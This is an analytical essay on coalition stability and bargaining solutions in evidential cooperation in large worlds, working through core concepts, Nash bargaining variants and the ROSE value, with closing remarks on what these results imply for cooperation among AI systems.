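In an example from Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis, the usual alpha-core counts a very unequal division as stable. Three agents each own one unit of a good, and each agent's utility is its own consumption minus the larger of the other two agents' consumption. Suppose agent 1 gets nothing and the others get 1.5 units each, so that agent 1's utility is −1.5. By leaving with its own unit, agent 1 could be sure of at least −1, since the other two would have only two units between them. But the usual alpha-core allows for the possibility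 that each of the others consumes three units, although only three exist in total. Leaving might then give agent 1 a utility of −2, so the division counts as stable.

Treutlein's A rules out spite of this kind but is still pessimistic. It takes the worst case separately for each pair of players, so a coalition may have to plan for several outsiders acting as members of alliances that could not all exist at once. It also allows very one-sided compromises, because devoting a whole coalition's effort to one member's values can be Pareto optimal even if the other members would do better alone.

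Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, give an example where less pessimistic expectations remove stability, although the game is additively separable. Three countries each choose an amount of pollution control, zᵢ, which benefits all three equally. Country i's payoff is

z₁ + z₂ + z₃ − zᵢ³/(3aᵢ²),

where aᵢ reflects its technical know-how or its size. A country acting alone chooses zᵢ = aᵢ. Two cooperating countries count the benefit to both and raise their amounts to √2 aᵢ, and if all three cooperate, they choose √3 aᵢ.

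Suppose every aᵢ is 1. Each country gets about 2.667 if all act alone and 3.464 if all cooperate. If one leaves while the other two continue to cooperate, it makes only a small effort but still benefits from theirs, and gets 1 + 2√2 − ⅓, or about 3.495. The other two get about 2.886 each, which is still more than if all acted alone, so they have reason to stay together. Full cooperation cannot give all three countries 3.495, because 3.464 is the highest average they can reach. When the countries differ, the payoffs each could get by being the only one to leave add up to 3.495 times a₁ + a₂ + a₃, while full cooperation yields only 3.464 times that sum.

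This is consistent with Treutlein's theorem. The A in the theorem assumes that when one country leaves, the other two may contribute as little as they would alone. If the countries are equal, a country then expects only 2.667 from leaving, so it prefers to stay. But two countries that gain from cooperating have little reason to stop cooperating when a third leaves.

Vohra and Ray allow unlimited transfers between the members of a coalition. Such transfers may not be possible in ECL, since agents can shift utility only through their available actions, and one agent's loss need not equal another's gain. With equal countries, however, the example does not depend on transfers, because their payoffs under full cooperation are already equal, and so are those of the two that remain.

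A more important difference for ECL is that an agent's decision to leave is evidence about what the others will do. If a second country leaves too, all three are on their own and each gets 2.667. A country that expects everyone to stay if it stays should therefore leave only if it thinks the chance of another country leaving with it is below about 4%. Closely correlated agents would seldom be that confident of leaving alone, so they would be much less tempted to leave than ordinary countries, though the temptation could return if the correlation were loose.

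### Without separability

Treutlein notes that the alpha-core can be empty in general games and leaves open what happens if some value systems violate additive separability. Scarf's 1971 theorem partly answers this question because it requires only quasi-concavity.

An average utilitarian values total welfare divided by total population. This average is at least t exactly when total welfare minus t times the population is at least zero. If the welfare and the number of people each player adds depend linearly on how the player divides its resources, this condition is linear too, so any mixture of two joint divisions that satisfy it also satisfies it. The average utilitarian's payoff is then quasi-concave, and if the other players' payoffs are too, the alpha-core is nonempty. The argument applies to definite divisions of resources, not to lotteries over them, because the expected value of a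 ratio need not be quasi-concave.

Suppose someone wants a theorem to have at least one proof somewhere, and either of two players would certainly prove it by working on it. If only the first works on it, or only the second, a proof is certain to exist. But if each works on it with an independent probability of one half, the chance of a proof is only 75%. This mixture is worse for this person than both of the plans it combines, so Scarf's theorem does not apply. A stable outcome may still exist, but Scarf's theorem doesn't guarantee one.

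Further conditions apply when there are infinitely many players. Askoura proves that, for a continuum of players, a slightly larger core is nonempty, where a coalition blocks only if its members gain by more than some fixed amount. The proof requires payoffs to be concave in everyone's actions and to satisfy a continuity condition uniformly across players. When payoffs depend on a player's own action and on the overall distribution of actions, even this larger core can be empty in a game that has a Nash equilibrium, as Askoura shows with an example.

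None of these results extends Treutlein's smaller core to average utilitarians. Without separability, what an outsider contributes to a player can depend on what everyone else does, so a fixed matrix A no longer describes it. The averaging proof also fails, because it adds up separate contributions. For average utilitarians, the only guarantee of stability so far assumes that those who leave expect the worst from the others.

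## Choosing a stable compromise, and what it asks of AI agents

Treutlein's theorem guarantees that stable outcomes exist, but a game can have many of them. Agents who cannot communicate all need to use the same rule for picking a single stable outcome. Treutlein leaves open which rule they should use, but suggests keeping the NBS and changing the disagreement point.

### A different disagreement point

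Treutlein proposes that each player's disagreement payoff should be the most it could get alone if the others formed whatever alliances were worst for it:

dⱼ = (the most that player j's own action can give j) + (sum of Aᵢⱼ over the other players i).

Here A is the matrix from Treutlein's existence theorem. He says that this disagreement point leads to a stable solution without involving threats, but the claim fails in both of his three-player games.

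In the first game, any player might end up alone, pursue only its own values and contribute nothing to the others. The disagreement point is therefore still (3, 3, 3), and the NBS is still (4.33, 4.33, 5.67). Players 1 and 2 still block the NBS because they can get 5 each by cooperating without player 3.

In the second game, player 3 can now count on only 5, so the disagreement point changes from (5, 5, 15) to (5, 5, 5). Let s be the total weight that players 1 and 2 put on option 3, with the rest on option 2. The payoffs are then (8 − s, 8 − s, 5 + 6s), and the product of the gains is

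(3 − s)² × 6s,

which is largest at s = 1. The NBS is (7, 7, 11). With the Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point it would have been (6, 6, 17), so players 1 and 2 do better than before. But they can get 8 each by leaving, so they block this outcome too.

The proposal only stops players from leaving alone, because a player's disagreement payoff doesn't reflect what it could achieve with a partner.

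Treutlein also points out that if the disagreement point is in the core, the NBS will be too. This holds because any coalition that could improve on the NBS could also have improved on the disagreement point. But if the disagreement point is in the core, no outcome is strictly better for everyone, since the grand coalition would otherwise block the disagreement point. That leaves almost nothing to bargain over, and choosing the disagreement point becomes as hard as choosing the compromise.

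### Maximizing over stable outcomes only

Vohra and Ray keep Nash's product but maximize it only over outcomes that no coalition blocks. They call the result the coalitional Nash solution and note that Compte and Jehiel derived the same formula in 2010. They still subtract each player's individual disagreement payoff, but they use what a coalition could get only to limit which outcomes are allowed. If the NBS had given players 1 and 2 more than 5 each in the first game, the 5 they could get together would have made no difference.

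Vohra and Ray derive the rule from versions of Nash's axioms and one new axiom. Suppose only two outcomes are feasible, no coalition blocks either, and the rule selects the first. Under the new axiom, the rule must still select the first outcome for at least one way of scaling up every player's payoffs by the same factors in both outcomes. The axiom excludes, for example, a formula that subtracts an average of what each player could get in various coalitions.

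In Treutlein's first game, the rule cannot choose among the stable outcomes, because they all give player 3 exactly its disagreement payoff of 3, which makes the product zero. Leaving players who cannot gain out of the product, as Treutlein does when defining a different disagreement point, would make the rule select (5, 5, 3). But this would violate one of Vohra and Ray's axioms, which requires the rule to be continuous. If a tiny change to the game let player 3 gain slightly, but only in outcomes where players 1 and 2 split their gains unevenly, the selected outcome could jump.

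In the second game, the rule has two answers. With (5, 5, 5) as the disagreement point, one stable outcome is (8, 8, 5), where players 1 and 2 always choose option 2. In the others, one of them sometimes chooses option 1 instead. If player 1 does so with probability w, the payoffs are (8 + w, 8 − 4w, 5 + 5w), and the product of the gains is

(3 + w)(3 − 4w)(5w).

This is largest at w ≈ 0.40, where the payoffs are about (8.40, 6.42, 6.98). Since players 1 and 2 have mirror-image options, (6.42, 8.40, 6.98) is just as good.

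There are two answers because a pair leaves only if both members gain, so satisfying either member is enough to keep the pair from leaving. A coin flip between the answers would satisfy neither player 1 nor player 2, because each would expect 7.41 and they can get 8 each by leaving.

Players who could talk might agree on one of the answers. Without communication, players 1 and 2 might each follow the answer that favours themselves. Both would then choose option 1 about 40% of the time, and the payoffs would be about (6.81, 6.81, 8.96), which is much worse for both than leaving together. If each followed the answer that favours the other, the payoffs would be (8, 8, 5). This is stable, but the product of the gains is zero because player 3 gains nothing.

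Correlation makes the problem worse, because players who reason alike in mirror-image positions should make mirror-image choices. But each outcome the rule selects requires one of them to use option 1 and the other not to. The only stable outcome that is symmetric between them is (8, 8, 5).

Vohra and Ray also consider a version in which a coalition can threaten only the division it would reach under the same rule. This suits ECL, where agents who leave together would presumably keep reasoning in the same way. In the first game, players 1 and 2 would split their gains equally if they left, so they can threaten only (5, 5). Giving one of them 5 is enough to stop them from leaving together. The solution is (5, 4, 3.67) or its mirror image, so player 3 now gains a little. In the second game, the solution is (8, 6.5, 8.3) or its mirror image.

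This version can select an outcome even when the core is empty, but it may have to treat identical players differently. In an example from Vohra and Ray, three identical players can share 1 unit if they all cooperate, while any two can share 0.8. If the three split equally, each gets a third, so any two would leave for 0.4 each. The solution therefore gives two players 0.4 and the third 0.2. Identical players who cannot communicate have no way to decide which of them should get 0.2.

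### Threats and the ROSE value

In 1953, Nash proposed another disagreement point, the threat point. Each player chooses what it would do if there were no agreement, aiming to improve its share of the eventual bargain. In Treutlein's two-player example, both players get 3 if they pursue their own interests, but the second player has an action that lowers its own payoff to 2 and the first player's to −3. With (3, 3) as the disagreement point, the NBS is (4, 4). With the threat point, (−3, 2), the NBS is (2.5, 4.75), which gives the first player less than the 3 it gets when both pursue their own interests.

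Treutlein doubts that such threats matter in ECL, since nobody makes any and rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion. Threats would not solve the stability problem anyway. In his first three-player game, the threat point is again (3, 3, 3).

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor objects that counting threats rewards players for inventing ways to hurt each other. Under a related rule that splits gains equally, a player gains $500 from having an option they don't care about but the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid. Diffractor prefers fallback actions that each player would want to take if negotiations failed. But there may be many of these, and with more than two players, a coalition's fallback depends on whether the outsiders fight each other or form teams. Different versions of the core also rest on different assumptions about what outsiders will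 do.

Treutlein suggests Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value, as a lead. To calculate it, we imagine the players moving in a random order, each giving those who move later just enough to go along with its plans. A player's value is its average payoff over all orders. A player gains nothing from being able to destroy another's utility unconditionally, though it can still gain from threats to punish only particular responses. Each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself alone, but stability requires this for groups as well. When players cannot pay each other in money, there can also be several ROSE solutions, which brings back the problem of choosing among them.

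### What AI agents would have to agree on

Treutlein thinks ECL could affect priorities in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. If the gains from cooperation are vast, it matters more that AI systems share the views on decision theory and ECL that humans would hold after ideal reflection. He adds that promoting ECL could also worsen other risks from advanced AI.

Because of the stability problem, AI systems that share a decision theory and accept ECL could still aim at different compromises. Treutlein lists the resulting losses as an open question. These losses are not always large. If player 1 follows the NBS in the first game while player 2 chooses option 2 every time, the payoffs are (4.67, 4.67, 4.33), and everyone still does better than without cooperation. In the second game, the mismatch described above leaves players 1 and 2 with about 1.2 units less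 each than if they had left together.

Greater intelligence might not solve this by itself. CLR's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that early artificial general intelligences might make incompatible demands of each other, because they could be capable in other ways without being skilled at bargaining. That paper is about agents that negotiate directly, which agents in ECL cannot even do.

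Superhuman systems might be able to use acausal trade instead of ECL. They might not even need to simulate each other, since *Acausal normalcy* argues that agents could reason about each other with less computation by writing proofs, which avoid the endless regress of simulations within simulations. Systems that could do this might be able to check which coalition a potential partner would join. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a post about common objections, points out that agents in ECL don't usually try to verify that others are cooperating. These agents would have to infer the coalition from their own reasoning.

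### Who correlates with whom

All of this assumes that agents with different values are correlated strongly enough to trade. DiGiovanni suspects that they mostly are not. He thinks his doubts about ECL as a guide to action probably apply to advanced superintelligences as well as to humans and early AI systems.

Treutlein's first game shows how much this matters. Suppose players 1 and 2 each represent a large group of agents who share that player's values. Let f be the share of player 1's correlated counterparts who have player 2's values, while the rest have player 1's. If the counterparts all choose option 2, each contributes 2.5 to player 1's values. If they all pursue their own values, those who share player 1's values contribute 3 each and the others contribute nothing, for an average of 3(1 − f). Player 1 therefore gains from cooperation between the groups if f is greater than 1/6.

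The NBS calculated earlier requires a higher f, above about 28%, because each counterpart spends some of its effort on player 3 and so contributes only about 2.17 to player 1's values. If f is between these two figures, players 1 and 2 gain by helping each other but lose if they also give player 3 as much help as that NBS requires. An NBS recalculated for the weaker correlation would still help player 3, but less. Weak correlation between value systems therefore favours small compromises even before anyone considers leaving a larger one.

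The gains from compromise shrink when fewer of an agent's correlated counterparts have different values. Suppose each agent divides one unit of resources between two value systems, and the value produced for each system is proportional to the square root of what it receives. If half of an agent's correlated counterparts have the other values, the best symmetric compromise raises everyone's expected utility by 41%. If only a quarter do, the gain is about 5%, because agents have less reason to give to the other side and fewer of their counterparts give anything back. Treutlein finds that gains fall more slowly when returns are logarithmic.

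### Separate blocs and excluded values

If no compromise among all the agents is stable, they may form separate blocs and lose some of the gains from cooperation. In Vohra and Ray's pollution example, when two of three equal countries cooperate and the third stays out, together they achieve about 53% of the gain that full cooperation would bring. According to Vohra and Ray, agreements break up this way when the losses are modest, because those who remain still have reason to cooperate.

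Separate blocs would also complicate broader claims about what superintelligent AI should do. *What can we say about the cosmic host* examines the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that there may be cosmic norms which superintelligent AI could discover and help us follow. One of its assumptions is that at least some advanced civilizations can coordinate on a large scale, including acausally. But these civilizations could coordinate and still form several blocs with different norms, and an AI would then have to work out which norms to follow.

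Values whose holders can do little for others are the most likely to be left out. Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* works from the principle that ECL recommends benefiting the values of people whose decisions might correlate with ours. By that standard, player 3 deserves help if its decisions correlate with those of players 1 and 2, but stability also depends on what player 3 can do for them. CLR's list of related posts includes *Are our choices analogous to AIs' choices?*, which is about correlation, and *Can we benefit the values of distant AIs?*, which is about what humans can offer. If humans could hardly benefit those AIs' values at all, human values would be in player 3's position in any compromise with them.

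A player left out of a coalition can lose rather than just gain nothing, as player 3 does in Treutlein's second game. Similarly, a bloc of AI systems could leave values not represented in it worse off than if none of its members had accepted ECL, even if none of them intends harm.

Agents who are uncertain about their own position have a reason to include weak contributors, but knowing more could remove that reason. Treutlein asks whether superintelligent AI could work out which values its potential cooperators hold, even if humans cannot. An AI that could do this, and also learned what each value system has to offer, would be much closer to players 1 and 2, who know the whole table. Unless it were updateless, it would have less reason to include player 3 than an agent that knew less.
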